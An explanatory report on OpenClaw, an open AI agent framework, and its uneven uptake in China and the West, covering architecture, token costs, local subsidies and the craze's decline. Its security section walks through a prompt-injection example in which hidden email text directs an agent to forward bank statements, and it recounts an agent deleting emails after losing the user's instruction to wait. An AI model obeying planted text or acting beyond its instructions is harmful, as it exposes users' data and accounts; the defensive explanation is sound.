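# How ordinary people took up open AI agent frameworks in China and in the West

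## What OpenClaw is and how it works on a person's computer

OpenClaw is a free, open-source program that lets an AI model operate a person's computer and online accounts. The user messages it through an app such as WhatsApp or Telegram, and it can search an inbox, edit files, control a web browser and send messages in the user's name. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version in November 2025, and in early 2026 it spread far beyond programmers. In China, cloud companies installed it for crowds of people and local governments offered subsidies. In the United States and Europe, it spread mainly among enthusiasts, while AI companies sold their own ready-made agents. By summer, the craze in China had faded.

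An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with tools, files and accounts, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) borrows the programmer Simon Willison's definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". OpenClaw is an open agent framework, meaning freely available code that connects a model to the user's computer, accounts and messaging apps. It doesn't include a model, so the user chooses one.

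### One request, step by step

OpenClaw's announcement of version 2.0 in August 2026 included an everyday example. If your brother messages you to ask which iPad you bought for your dad, you can tell OpenClaw to find the answer and send it to him instead of searching your email for the receipt yourself.

If the user types that request into Telegram, it goes to a program called the Gateway, which runs all the time on the user's laptop, on a spare machine at home or on a server rented from a cloud company. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, a single Gateway on each machine holds the connections to all the chat apps, and by default only programs on that machine can reach it. Users who want to connect from elsewhere are supposed to use a private network or an encrypted tunnel. A running copy of the framework is called an instance, and if its user opens the Gateway to the public internet,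 where strangers can reach it, it is an exposed instance.

The Gateway checks that the sender is on the list of permitted people. OpenClaw then assembles a long text for the model. According to Pirch and colleagues, this text contains the request, the chat history, the user's preferences, long-term memory, and descriptions of the available tools and skills. Some of this comes from a few plain-text files created during "hatching", the first conversation after installation, in which the user picks the agent's name and style of reply.

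OpenClaw then sends all of that text to the model, which usually runs on the servers of a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek. The user pays that company through a subscription or an API key, a password that the company uses to bill model use to an account. The files and chat logs stay on a machine the user chooses, but unless the user runs a model at home, whatever the model works on passes through the company's servers, including the text of any email that a search turns up. This limits one of the project's main selling points, the user's control over their own data, which Steinberger promised in the January post that gave OpenClaw its present name: "Your infrastructure. Your keys. Your data."

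The model returns either a reply or a request for a tool, in a fixed format that OpenClaw can parse. Here the first response would be a request to search the mailbox for "iPad". OpenClaw runs the search with the user's own login, adds the results to the text and sends everything back to the model. The second response is a request to open the receipt, and the third is a request to message the brother. OpenClaw carries out each request and adds the result to the text. On the fourth call, the model returns a reply reporting that the job is done, and the Gateway delivers it in Telegram.

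A tool is a small program with a defined job. When Willison (2026) asked an instance to list its tools at the start of February, the list included reading and editing files, running commands, searching the web and controlling a browser. A skill is an add-on folder of instructions, sometimes with code, that teaches an agent a task such as managing email or trading shares. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba et al., 2026) divides a skill into three layers: a description that helps the model pick the right skill, the instructions themselves, and supporting material such as scripts and templates. Only the description goes to the model every time, and the instructions load when a task needs them.

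Pirch and colleagues point out that a skill only describes how to reach a goal. The model picks the tools as it goes along, so the same skill can produce different actions on different days. Online marketplaces offer more than a million skills, most of them written by volunteers and strangers. According to TechRadar's *What are OpenClaw Skills?*, the project itself advises users to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and read them before switching them on. Few people who have never used a command line could follow that advice.

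A timer can also start the loop without a message. For example, an agent can check a parent's inbox every hour for emails from their child's school and alert the parent when homework is due.

### Why an agent uses so many tokens

AI companies charge for model use by the token, a fragment of text that averages about four characters in English. They set prices per million tokens, with different rates for text going into the model and text coming out.

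In the loop above, each call to the model has to carry everything relevant with it. A chatbot works this way too, and resends the conversation with every new question. The difference is that an agent resends it with every step. If the standing material (instructions, tool descriptions, memory) comes to *P* tokens, and each step adds *r* tokens of results, then a task that takes *n* calls sends the model

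*nP* + *r* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens.

If *P* is 10,000 and *r* is 2,000, round numbers chosen for illustration, the four calls of the iPad errand send 52,000 tokens. A task of 30 calls has seven or eight times as many steps but sends about 1.17 million tokens, more than twenty times as many, because the second term grows with the square of the number of calls. The same model answering one short question, with no tools or files attached, might take in a few hundred tokens.

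Those figures are well within the software's limits. According to OpenClaw's *Token use and costs*, the default limits allow up to 60,000 characters of standing files, or roughly 15,000 tokens of English, and a single tool result can run to 64,000 characters on models that accept very long inputs. *Token Usage Analysis*, by the developer justinhuangcode, ranks the accumulated session history as the largest consumer of tokens. Many model companies charge less for text they have processed recently, but the discount lapses after a while. An agent that checks the inbox on a timer uses tokens even when there is nothing to report.

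When the history grows too long for the model, OpenClaw replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. This saves tokens but can lose information. Willison quotes Summer Yue, a user who had told OpenClaw to suggest emails for deletion and do nothing until told to. The inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, the summary left out her instruction, and the agent began deleting emails.

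Companies that sell model access by the token earn far more from a person with an agent that runs often than from a person with a chatbot. Cloud companies also earn fees by renting out servers for agents to run on.

### Why the useful part is also the dangerous part

For the iPad errand, an OpenClaw agent needs access to a mailbox and permission to send messages. Other errands require passwords, documents, a calendar or a bank login. Without such access, the agent would be fairly safe but would have little to do. Lex Fridman, introducing Steinberger in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, says the program is both powerful and dangerous because people can give it access to "all of your stuff".

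OpenClaw's access is riskier because the model also reads text written by strangers, in emails, web pages and attachments. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an agent mistakes text hidden in a message, web page or file for its user's instructions. In the example, one of the emails that mention an iPad might contain an instruction, in white letters on a white background, for any AI assistant to forward the last ten bank statements to a certain address. The model receives that line in the same stream of text as the user's request. Pirch and colleagues examined four agents of this type, including OpenClaw, and found that all four put trusted and untrusted text into one shared context. If the model mistakes the planted line for a request from the user, OpenClaw can forward the statements, because it already has access to the mailbox and can send email. The attacker needs only the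 user's email address and doesn't have to break into the computer.

Restricting who may write to the agent therefore doesn't solve the problem, as OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* explains. The same page reports a 2026 contest with 272,000 attacks across 41 scenarios, in which the success rate was 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both models from 2025. The organisers counted an attack only if the agent did the harmful thing and hid it from the user, so the share of attacks that caused some harm was presumably higher. A 0.5% success rate means about one success in 200 attempts, and anyone can send 200 emails. Attackers who adapt to a particular defence have succeeded more than 80% of the time in published tests. Smaller and cheaper models are easier to fool, and token costs push people towards them.

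As a defence, OpenClaw puts markers around outside text so that the model can recognise it. Users can also require approval for each command or confine the agent to a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the machine, though they have to turn the sandbox on themselves. Written safety rules in the agent's instruction files are weaker still because, as Pirch and colleagues observe, only the model enforces them and later text can override them. Most of the stronger measures also make the agent less convenient. For example, it is much less useful as an assistant if it has to ask before every step.

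### Frameworks, packaged agents and chatbot personas

The word "agent" complicates any comparison between countries. Pirch and colleagues note that the field has no agreed terminology, and usage is even looser in China, where companies use one word, *zhinengti*, for at least three kinds of product.

An open framework such as OpenClaw leaves the user to choose the model, accounts, skills and level of protection. A packaged agent is a finished product that a single company sells or hosts, and that company makes most of these choices. It may or may not contain OpenClaw code. Microsoft's Scout, an always-on agent for offices, runs on OpenClaw technology. The Information reported that the Californian start-up Genspark gives each customer of its Genspark Claw a separate virtual computer in the cloud, so that malware or bad code should do less damage. Anthropic's Cowork is a sibling product to its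 programming agent, Claude Code.

A chatbot persona is a character that people talk to, such as a tutor, a fictional boyfriend or a historical emperor. It has a name and a manner of speaking, but it only produces text and cannot access anyone's files or delete their emails. Many of the "agents" counted in news reports about Chinese platforms may be personas, so comparing those figures with counts of OpenClaw instances would be meaningless.

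With one-click deployment, a cloud company sets up an instance of OpenClaw on a rented server without manual configuration. This still counts as using the open framework, because the customer gets OpenClaw itself, with all its settings and risks. But it is a borderline case, because the customer skips the installation, which was the hard part for most people.

### From Warelay to OpenClaw 2.0

Steinberger's project began on 24 November 2025 as Warelay, a tool for relaying WhatsApp messages. Willison traced its later names through the project's version history: Clawdis on 3 December, Clawdbot in early January, Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw on 30 January. "Clawd" was a pun on Anthropic's model Claude, and Anthropic's lawyers asked for a name change. The project kept its lobster mascot, which is why agents of this type are nicknamed "claws".

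On 14 February Steinberger announced on his personal site, steipete, that he was joining OpenAI, where he wanted to build "an agent that even my mum can use". Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote the next day that OpenClaw would live in a foundation with OpenAI's support. OpenClaw was not yet that easy to use, and a freeCodeCamp tutorial from the same year, *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*, requires an API key, a machine that stays on and some comfort with typing commands.

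The OpenClaw Foundation is an American non-profit with a full-time staff. In its launch announcement, OpenClaw says it wants to be "the Switzerland of AI", neutral between models and companies. Its neutrality has limits, since OpenAI is a major donor and employs Steinberger, who still makes the technical decisions. Yet the partners include Tencent, the Chinese company behind the messaging app WeChat, which pays full-time maintainers to work on security and stability. By July, according to AI Engineer, the foundation reported working with more than 30 organisations.

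Version 2.0, with work from 933 contributors, followed on 30 August. It was mainly meant to make setup easier. The installer now looks for the user's existing ChatGPT or Claude subscription, and the user can finish the configuration by chatting with the agent.

By then OpenClaw had plenty of rivals:

- Hermes Agent, from the American company Nous Research, is a similar personal assistant with an added layer for improving itself, by the description in the online guide Agentic AI.
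- NanoClaw has a core of only about 4,000 lines of code, short enough for one person to check, and runs everything in isolated containers by default.
- IronClaw puts security first and accepts fewer features in return.
- Nanobot aims for the smallest and most readable code.
- NemoClaw, from the chipmaker Nvidia, runs OpenClaw inside a protective shell.

Observers disagree about why the same free program was taken up so differently in China and in the West (here the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom). Some say China's platforms and local governments created a mass market for agents by removing the difficulty and much of the cost of getting started. Sceptics say the craze was driven by promotion from companies selling servers and tokens, and did not last. Others argue that agents reached ordinary users in the West as packaged products that didn't require installing a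 framework.

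## The view that China's platforms and local governments created a mass market

Some observers regard the OpenClaw craze as an early sign of a lasting Chinese advantage in spreading AI. The fullest statement of this view is *China’s platform economy is an AI deployment engine*, published no earlier than late May 2026 by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. It assumes that the winner of the AI race between the United States and China, if there is one, will be the country that uses the latest AI on the largest scale. American companies still make the best models, but CFR thinks China is better at getting AI to people because its internet companies compete hard for users, its officials push adoption and much of its public is comfortable with new technology.

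The argument applies especially well to agents because they depend on access to accounts. Tencent and Alibaba each own messaging, payment and shopping services, and can connect an agent to all of them without a rival's permission. In the United States, a skilled user can link OpenClaw to WhatsApp or iMessage, but CFR notes that neither has a one-click connection. Chinese regulators have also forced rival platforms to open up to each other before, notably in a 2021 campaign against the "walled gardens" of Tencent and Alibaba. CFR speculates that regulators could eventually do the same for agents.

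Steinberger expressed a similar view in a late-March interview with Bloomberg, available in a retranslation from Chinese as *Interview with the founder of OpenClaw* (Ghaffary, 2026). He thought the United States could learn from China's faster adoption and different appetite for risk, although he considered neither country's approach perfect. He said that using OpenClaw might get you fired at some American companies, whereas at many Chinese ones "you might get fired if you don't use OpenClaw". A Chinese company had shown him a table listing every employee and what that person had automated that day. This is one man's impression, formed partly in conversations with Chinese companies that had a business interest in his program. Still, it suggests that pressure from employers also contributed to adoption, which the pictures of queues don't show.

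### From the queue to the one-click install

Many people couldn't install OpenClaw unaided. Xiong's newsletter essay *Raising Claws* describes a lawyer who needed seven hours over two attempts, and a 29-year-old marketer who gave up and switched to a packaged agent from NetEase Youdao. It also describes a twelve-year-old who installed OpenClaw in 45 minutes.

Tencent first solved this problem by hand. On 6 March 2026, nearly 1,000 people queued outside its headquarters in Shenzhen, where engineers from its cloud division set up OpenClaw on their laptops for free. The crowd included students, retirees and office workers, according to the Fortune article *Raise a lobster* (Gordon, 2026). On 11 March people queued for the same service at Baidu's headquarters in Beijing. *OpenClaw takes China by storm* (ETO, 2026), a digest of Chinese technology news, reports that organisers had also held simultaneous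 events in three cities by mid-March.

People called all this "raising lobsters", or *yang longxia* in Chinese. The lobster comes from OpenClaw's logo, and *yang* is the verb for keeping an animal or bringing up a child. The phrase also covers the period after installation, when the owner has to train the agent and keep paying for tokens, which users call "lobster feed".

Freelancers on the resale site Xianyu soon began charging 100 to 200 yuan (about $14 to $29) to install OpenClaw remotely and 500 yuan or more for a house call, according to Xiong. CFR mentions a Beijing programmer whose side business took 7,000 orders and grew to more than 100 employees within weeks. Installers would also remove the program for another fee if the customer changed their mind.

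One-click deployment then made much of this work unnecessary. Within a few weeks, Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, JD.com and Baidu had all adopted OpenClaw or some version of it on their cloud services.

The companies also released their own versions. On 9 March Tencent started testing QClaw, an assistant for Windows and Mac computers built on OpenClaw. DoNews' *QClaw*, a page of dated news items, lists one-click deployment and a direct link to WeChat and QQ, Tencent's messaging apps, among the assistant's features. The user types a command into a WeChat chat, the agent carries it out on the user's computer, and the result appears in the same chat. WeChat has about 1.3 billion monthly users, so most people in China already had the app they would need to send commands. On 18 March Tencent moved the link into a mini-program, a small app that runs inside WeChat, and added a gallery of ready-made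 skills that people could start with one tap.

Other versions arrived at about the same time:

- Tencent's WorkBuddy is an agent for office work, which people can also control through WeChat.
- ByteDance's ArkClaw runs in the cloud and works closely with Feishu, the company's office app.
- Alibaba released CoPaw, which divides its work between the user's computer and the cloud, and JVS Claw, which 中国证券报 (2026), the China Securities Journal, describes as OpenClaw for mobile phones.
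- Zhipu, a company that makes AI models, released AutoClaw, which installs on a computer with one click.
- Two other model makers, MiniMax and Moonshot, released MaxClaw and Kimi Claw.
- Baidu followed on 22 March with DuMate, a version for businesses with a sandbox and controls on what the agent may do.

Most of these are packaged agents, and someone who used only QClaw might never have learned that it contained OpenClaw code. The crowds in Shenzhen came for an open framework, but within days the big companies were steering people towards their own products. Some of those products still depended on decisions OpenClaw's developers made far away. DoNews' *openclaw* records that an OpenClaw update on 24 March rebuilt the plug-in system and broke many plug-ins, including Tencent's WeChat connector.

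### What the companies gained

Cloud companies rented out servers and sold tokens. CFR estimates that an agent task uses five to thirty times as many tokens as a chatbot conversation. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, put the figure at "hundreds of times", though 360 was also selling lobster products.

The platforms' larger incentive was to own the agent that people use. If people come to order food, book trains and answer customers through an agent, the company that owns it decides which services it uses. An investor or analyst in the China Securities Journal report predicts that whoever controls agents' entry point, tools and permissions will be closest to owning the next application platform. Tencent had particular reason to move quickly because its chatbot Yuanbao had 109 million users in March, compared with 315 million for ByteDance's Doubao. An agent inside WeChat offered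 Tencent a way to catch up.

Model makers gained customers without recruiting them one by one. Chinese AI companies had been spending heavily to attract people to their chatbots, and a report in ETO's digest describes OpenClaw's demand for tokens as a way for MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu to avoid that expense. They could compete on price. Xiong lists MiniMax's M2.5 at $0.30 per million tokens and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at $5, and reports nearly equal scores on a standard programming test. MiniMax's shares rose 27.4% in less than a week in March as investors took notice.

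Supporters of the Chinese-advantage view also cite OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models. Gordon reports that Chinese models overtook American ones there in early February, by share of tokens among the nine most used models. By early April the top six were all Chinese. This shows that Chinese models sold well, but not that ordinary Chinese people were using agents. Chinese models also took the lead a month before the queue in Shenzhen, and MiniMax earned over 70% of its 2025 revenue abroad.

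China Briefing's *China Agentic AI OpenClaw Boom* (2026), from a publisher that advises foreign businesses, concludes that the spread was "not primarily a cultural phenomenon" and attributes it to cheap model calls, competition between cloud companies and official support. The first two causes seem well supported. In March, almost every large technology company in China had its own reason to put an agent on people's computers and could do so within days. It is less clear how much official money contributed.

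### What local governments paid for

Local officials mainly wanted start-ups, especially "one-person companies", in which a single founder works with agents instead of employees. This policy predates the OpenClaw craze, which gave officials a popular name to attach to it. Shenzhen Daily's *Shenzhen Action Plan for Building a Pioneer AI OPC Entrepreneurship Ecosystem (2026-2027)* (2026) summarises a city plan, in force since 1 January, that calls for more than ten communities of such companies by the end of 2027.

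Longgang, the Shenzhen district where Huawei is based, released ten draft measures on 7 March, the day after the Tencent queue. The high-tech zone in Wuxi, a city near Shanghai, followed on 9 March with twelve. The main offers below come from the draft Longgang published (深圳市龙岗区) and from a compilation by the state news agency Xinhua, 环球网's *多地宣布下场“养龙虾*.

| Purpose | Longgang | Wuxi High-Tech Zone |
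|---|---|---|
| Free installation | A subsidy of unstated size for platforms that open "lobster service zones" | All costs, up to 1 million yuan, for platforms that provide free deployment and developer kits |
| Development | Up to 2 million yuan for important code, skills for the district's main industries, or applications that work with robots and similar devices | Up to 5 million yuan for key technologies such as robots and automated inspection |
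| Use by firms | Up to 40% of a project's cost, at most 2 million yuan per firm a year | 20% of the purchase price, at most 2 million yuan, for projects that win an annual selection |
| Computing | Three months free for firms that join an approved one-person-company community | Up to 300,000 yuan a year per organisation for research on the zone's own computing platform |
| New companies | Up to 10 million yuan as an equity investment at the seed stage | Up to three years of free office space |

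Press accounts were imprecise about some of these terms. Gordon calls Longgang's 10 million yuan "grants", but under the draft a public fund would take a stake in the company. Xiong describes a general subsidy of 30% on the cost of using models, up to 1 million yuan a year, but the draft limits it to firms that generate media content with leading Chinese models. Wuxi also attached security conditions. OpenClaw deployments would have to be certified as compatible with domestic technology, and cloud platforms would have to give each agent as little access as possible, block sensitive folders and hold regular attack drills.

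Other local governments followed, some with larger sums. On 10 March Longhua, another Shenzhen district, proposed up to 20 million yuan for key agent projects, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Longhua unveils draft policy to accelerate AI agent industry* (2026). Hefei's high-tech zone offered computing vouchers worth up to 10 million yuan. Changshu, a smaller city near Shanghai, offered founders 30 days of free office space, lodging and meals.

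Very little of this support was for ordinary people. A retiree in Longgang could benefit from a free installation desk, and perhaps from a 30% discount on a "lobster box", a home storage device with an agent ready to run. Almost everything else was for firms, founders, developers and the operators of shared offices. The timing also weakens this view, because Longgang published its measures after the crowd had gathered at Tencent, and they were a draft for public comment with the start date left blank. The money can't have caused the craze, although announcements of official support probably added to it for the rest of March.

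Local governments kept supporting companies after the excitement faded. In June the Haizhu district of Guangzhou adopted final measures for AI firms of up to ten people. The district pays up to half the computing costs of firms that use enough tokens, to a limit of 200,000 yuan a year, according to a report in the Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报, *单项扶持最高500万元！广州海珠出台人工智能OPC创新发展措施*, 2026). The same month Longgang advertised a free seven-day course for founders, with 40 places, in which students would build agents on the Coze platform instead of OpenClaw (罗, *龙岗启动免费OPC创业培训 有意者可登录“技能广东”官网报名*, 2026).

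In September Longgang launched a business assistant and with it gave away up to 1 billion tokens per firm. An official quoted in *又一龙搭子投入使用，龙岗将AI全面嵌入企业服务体系* (颜, 2026) valued that amount at about 10,000 yuan. The giveaway totalled 100 billion tokens, enough to give 100 firms the maximum, in a district with some 30,000 industrial companies. At the official's rate it was worth about 1 million yuan, a modest sum for a programme meant to give every firm an agent.

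### What the "AI Plus" percentages measure

A national target lay behind the local schemes. In August 2025, before OpenClaw existed, China's State Council (its cabinet) set out the "AI Plus" initiative, which urges every part of the economy to adopt AI. It called for a penetration rate of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030.

The official 90% target is for the "application penetration rate" of "new-generation intelligent terminals, agents and the like", not necessarily for the share of Chinese people who have an agent. Terminals are devices, which could include phones, computers, cars and glasses with AI features. The wording doesn't specify whether the percentage refers to people, households, companies or devices sold, or how much use would count. China could plausibly meet the target by replacing old phones, even if hardly anyone ran an agent that reads their email.

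Local governments have copied the phrase and sometimes shortened the deadline. Jiangsu province, which includes Wuxi, set a target of over 70% for agents by 2027, according to 虎嗅网's *北京发布全国首个省级智能体专项政策，十条措施推动智能体技术落地与交付* (2026), on the technology site Huxiu. Longgang wants to pass 90% by 2028, two years ahead of the national date, according to an October report by 颜 (2026), *龙岗建设省级AI实验区，两年后将落地千个智能应用标杆场景*. In July, Beijing's city government announced ten measures on agents, including subsidies for buyers of certain new smart devices and encouragement for districts to hand out token vouchers. These targets and measures seem to be the best evidence for CFR's claim that official metrics push adoption. The metrics do affect what officials do, but they reward the spread of devices and applications, so an official can report progress without knowing whether anyone finds the agents useful.

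### Are people in China keener on AI?

Surveys find that people in China are much more positive about AI than people in the United States. In a 2024 poll by the research company Ipsos, 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". Ipsos surveyed nearly 24,000 adults online in 32 countries. It cautions that its respondents in China are more urban, educated and affluent than the general population, so the true gap may be smaller.

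The Ipsos question is about AI in general, not about trusting an agent with one's accounts. CFR cites a YouGov poll in which 68% of Americans said they distrusted AI acting on their behalf, but it doesn't give the question's wording, the sample size or a comparable figure for China. The polls therefore don't show whether people in China trust agents more or simply like AI more.

Some people queued out of anxiety as well as enthusiasm. An organiser of an installation evening in a Beijing bar told the American broadcaster NPR that many people didn't really know what OpenClaw was but worried about not having it (Ruwitch 2026, *Building AI bots becomes the latest viral craze in China*). *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (Global Voices 2026) describes widespread fear of being shut out of the job market. People who install an agent out of fear may not trust it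 or have any use for it. By September, analysts were arguing that outsiders may have overstated the public's excitement, though optimism about AI in general was still higher in China (Capelouto 2026, *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China*).

### From installation to use

The argument is weakest when it moves from installing an agent to using it. The Beijing evening had free drinks, token vouchers for anyone who could keep a shuttlecock in the air for ten kicks, and tables of people offering help. An AI blogger there thought at least half the crowd would never end up using OpenClaw because it was too technical. That was one person's guess about one event, but other accounts are similar. *China's OpenClaw craze*, an article from the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, describes lobster-raising as mostly "entertainment and experimentation" for individuals. Global Voices reports that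 many enthusiasts lost heart in less than a month because an agent took so much time, skill and money.

Most of the evidence for a mass market comes from the early stages of adoption. CFR cites the queues, the 7,000 installation orders and a 40% rise in computer sales on Alibaba's shopping site Tmall in March, as people bought machines to run agents on. Buying a computer takes more commitment than queuing, but it still happens before the agent has done any work. DoNews reports that QClaw passed a million users within a week of testing, but this also counts people who tried it. CFR's finding that China had nearly twice as many active instances as the United States is closer to a measure of use. But it dates from mid-March, the height of the craze, and by September the United States had more.

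Some people did use agents for work. CFR lists owners who used them to reply to takeaway customers and translate live broadcasts. In the Futian district of Shenzhen, civil servants used "civic lobsters" to analyse residents' complaints and check permit applications, and each agent had a named official as its guardian. These users already had repetitive work to hand over and a reason to keep paying for an agent. Most people in the queue did not, and the platforms could do less to help with that. According to Xiong, big companies had made agents easier to deploy and subsidies had made them cheaper, but people still had to work out what to do with them. Tencent tried to help with this by offering a gallery of ready-made skills.

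Xiong nevertheless believes that the craze had a lasting effect because it taught "hundreds of millions of ordinary people" that AI can act as well as talk. The essay gives no data for that number, which is hard to reconcile with a million users for an assistant backed by WeChat. Many more people probably watched videos of lobster agents than ran one. Watching may have changed what they expect from AI, but it doesn't create a market for agents.

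Two days after the retranslated Bloomberg interview appeared, Steinberger told AFP that he worried about the "cottage industry" trying to make OpenClaw simpler to install. "I purposefully didn't make it simpler", he said in AFP's *OpenClaw creator says AI agent future is coming* (2026), because he wanted people to stop and learn about mistakes and prompt injection first. In his view, the difficulty that Chinese companies removed had been a kind of safety feature. He could consistently admire China's willingness to experiment and dislike the way it brought in beginners, but his support for the Chinese-advantage view is less straightforward than his remark about getting fired suggests.

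OpenClaw's fading popularity doesn't settle whether China has a lasting advantage, because CFR's argument is about platforms rather than this one program. Tencent will shut QClaw down on 24 December, as TechNode's *Tencent’s QClaw to stop operating on December 24* (2026) reports, but it still has WorkBuddy and WeChat. In March, Chinese companies showed that they can put an unfamiliar and rather difficult tool in front of a very large number of people within days. That ability will become a lasting lead only if a later product gives people a reason to come back to it.

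## The view that the craze was promotion and did not last

Sceptics took the same queues as a sign that demand for agents was weak. Catherine Thorbecke, who covers Asian technology for Bloomberg Opinion, made this argument a few weeks into the craze, in a column that also ran in the Taipei Times. She thought the queues showed that OpenClaw was "still a techie tool that ordinary people need help figuring out how to use". She expected the consumer craze to burn out because the program was too glitchy and awkward for people without some background in software.

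Chinese technology writers came to similar conclusions, mostly afterwards. In *小龙虾，散场了* (2026), roughly "The lobster party is over", a columnist on the technology site TMTPost recalls a warning from the spring that people who need someone else to install the program will get little use out of it. By the end of August, a Chinese outlet was calling the lobster a "relic of the past". Capelouto, who links the phrase to issue 373 of the ChinAI newsletter, attributes the decline mainly to the high barrier to entry and steep token costs.

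Jeffrey Ding, who writes the ChinAI newsletter, has long held a view of China opposite to CFR's. *China's Overhyped Embodied AI Sector* (Ding, 2026) describes "a substantial diffusion deficit in AI", meaning roughly that China is worse at spreading AI through its economy than at developing it. Ding also mocks people who have visited a few of China's biggest cities and argue from anecdotes. That issue is about robots, but photographs of retirees with lobsters are much the same kind of evidence.

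### Fear of missing out

Many people wanted the software even though it was hard to use, and Thorbecke wrote that "much of the hype was pure fear of missing out". The TMTPost columnist describes how the fear spread. Developers were the first to enjoy OpenClaw, and they talked about it among themselves. Then posts went viral on social media with titles promising that AI would do the work while you lay back and earned money, or that three days of lessons would bring in 10,000 yuan a month. Posts about OpenClaw drew so many views that people in the industry wrote more of them and praised the program more warmly than they otherwise might have. Readers who didn't know what a token was came to believe they were about to miss a huge opportunity.

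Worry about jobs made such posts more persuasive. *The Country Cramming for the AI Revolution* (2026), a New York Magazine article, describes an evening in May on the edge of Hangzhou, where ten professionals in their twenties met in a living room to learn AI from a friend. Their generation faces 18.9% unemployment, and many of them call themselves one-person companies. The friend was teaching Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and the first lesson was how to get around OpenAI's block on users in China. Two months after the Shenzhen queue, people like these still felt they had to learn AI, but they were learning tools other than OpenClaw.

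The technology blogger Yuan Guoxing wrote, in a post translated by Global Voices, that people worried about the cost if they installed a lobster and about being left behind if they didn't. Even state-funded media thought the marketing was making people too anxious and tried to cool the excitement.

None of these writers surveyed the people in the queues, so fear of missing out is a plausible explanation, but nobody has measured how much of the demand it accounts for. It also explains only why people installed the software, not whether they kept using it. Plenty of people learned to use spreadsheets because they feared for their jobs, then kept using them for decades because spreadsheets were useful.

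### Who paid for the demand

Sceptics also attribute the craze to promotion. ByteDance's office app Feishu began daily OpenClaw tutorials on 6 March, the day of the Tencent queue. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Feishu also raised the number of free requests an agent could make to the app, to encourage people to run their agents there. According to China Innovation Watch, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 became OpenClaw's default free model, and OpenClaw subsidised the computing. Many newcomers may therefore have tried an agent before they knew what it cost to run.

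Tencent's plan for QClaw was fairly clear in March 2026. That month, Sun (2026), on TMTPost's English site, described the version inside WeChat as a free product for building habits among the general public. Tencent would earn its money from developers and from offices that bought WorkBuddy.

The essay *China is Devouring OpenClaw Raw* compares the craze with the rush around DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, when chipmakers hurried to support the model, local governments followed, and machines with preinstalled AI became fashionable to sell. Suppliers can create a lot of visible activity this way before it is clear what buyers will do with the product.

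Free trials are a normal way to launch software, though, and don't prove that demand was fake. QClaw seems to have had little advertising. The TMTPost columnist says it began with a team of five and no marketing budget. The more serious problem was that serving each user could cost more than the user paid. The columnist estimates that a QClaw subscription was perhaps a few tens of yuan a month, and an unnamed investor blamed the lobsters' decline on revenue that could not cover the costs. Tencent could afford to lose money on each user for a while, but only if enough of them stayed and eventually paid more.

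### One user's monthly bill

People who ran OpenClaw themselves paid these costs directly. Yuan put the price of a Mac Mini, the small Apple computer that many people bought for their agent, at 4,300 yuan or more, and the rent for a basic server at 50 to 200 yuan a month.

Suppose that someone rents a server for 100 yuan a month, pays an installer 150 yuan to set up the program remotely, and gives the agent one job a day that takes 30 calls to the model. With the illustrative figures used earlier, each job sends the model 1.17 million tokens, or about 35 million a month. At the prices Xiong listed, $0.30 and $5 per million tokens, and about seven yuan to the dollar, the bill looks like this:

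| Yuan | Cheap model (M2.5) | Stronger model (Opus 4.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Rented server, per month | 100 | 100 |
| Tokens, per month | 74 | 1,230 |
| **Monthly total** | **174** | **1,330** |
| Remote installation, once | 150 | 150 |
| **First month** | **324** | **1,480** |

A Mac Mini that lasted three years would cost about 120 yuan a month to buy, so buying instead of renting makes little difference. The table leaves out the cost of text the model writes, which is higher per token, and the discounts for text it has recently processed, which can be large. Claude is not officially available in mainland China, so the second column is a guide to the price of a leading model rather than to what many people in Shenzhen paid.

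China's National Bureau of Statistics put the average wage in urban private firms at about 69,500 yuan for 2024, or 5,800 yuan a month. The agent with the cheap model would cost 3% of that monthly wage, and the one with the stronger model 23%. A packaged agent at a few tens of yuan would cost around 1%, and the user would not need to rent a server or pay an installer.

At that wage, an hour of work is worth about 33 yuan. The cheap agent would have to save its owner roughly five hours a month to pay for itself, and the stronger one 40 hours. Someone who answers customers all day might save that much time. The TMTPost columnist doubts that most people would, since they use their computers to watch videos and write the occasional document. An agent can add up a spreadsheet and send it to your phone, but doing it yourself takes ten seconds.

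Agents add to the bill even when they have nothing to do. OpenClaw agents check in every 30 minutes, according to Tech Buzz China Insider, or 48 times a day. If each check sends only the 10,000 tokens of standing material, an agent with no tasks still uses about 14 million tokens a month. That would cost around 30 yuan with the cheap model and 500 yuan with the stronger one.

Heavy use costs far more. China Innovation Watch, citing TMTPost, puts a power user's consumption at up to 50 million tokens a day. Even at MiniMax's price, that costs more than 3,000 yuan a month, over half the average private-sector wage. Yuan's own estimates range from 30 to 80 yuan a month for an agent that barely runs to hundreds of yuan a day for one with a top model. Users also pay for an agent's failed attempts. A Fudan University researcher quoted by the TMTPost columnist pointed out that the extra reasoning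 and testing an agent does as it tries different approaches uses more tokens, while the risk of mistakes remains.

The most frightening stories are harder to assess. According to the columnist, one programmer set up an API key incorrectly, and the agent called the model in a loop in the early hours, spending 12,000 yuan in three days. This can happen when an agent has no spending limit. But the columnist also estimates that a single slide presentation takes over 100 million tokens, twice the power user's daily total, so the column's figures probably describe extreme cases.

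### From installing to removing

In February, programmers were making good money installing OpenClaw in people's homes. By April, some were visiting homes to remove it. Miao Zheng noted on the technology site Huxiu that the whole cycle had taken two months. Thorbecke also noticed the change and added that the helpers charged to clean up afterwards too, for example by recovering files that an agent had deleted. By then, The Wire China's *How the OpenClaw Frenzy Is Testing China’s AI Commitment* described a backlash from people who called themselves "lobster victims".

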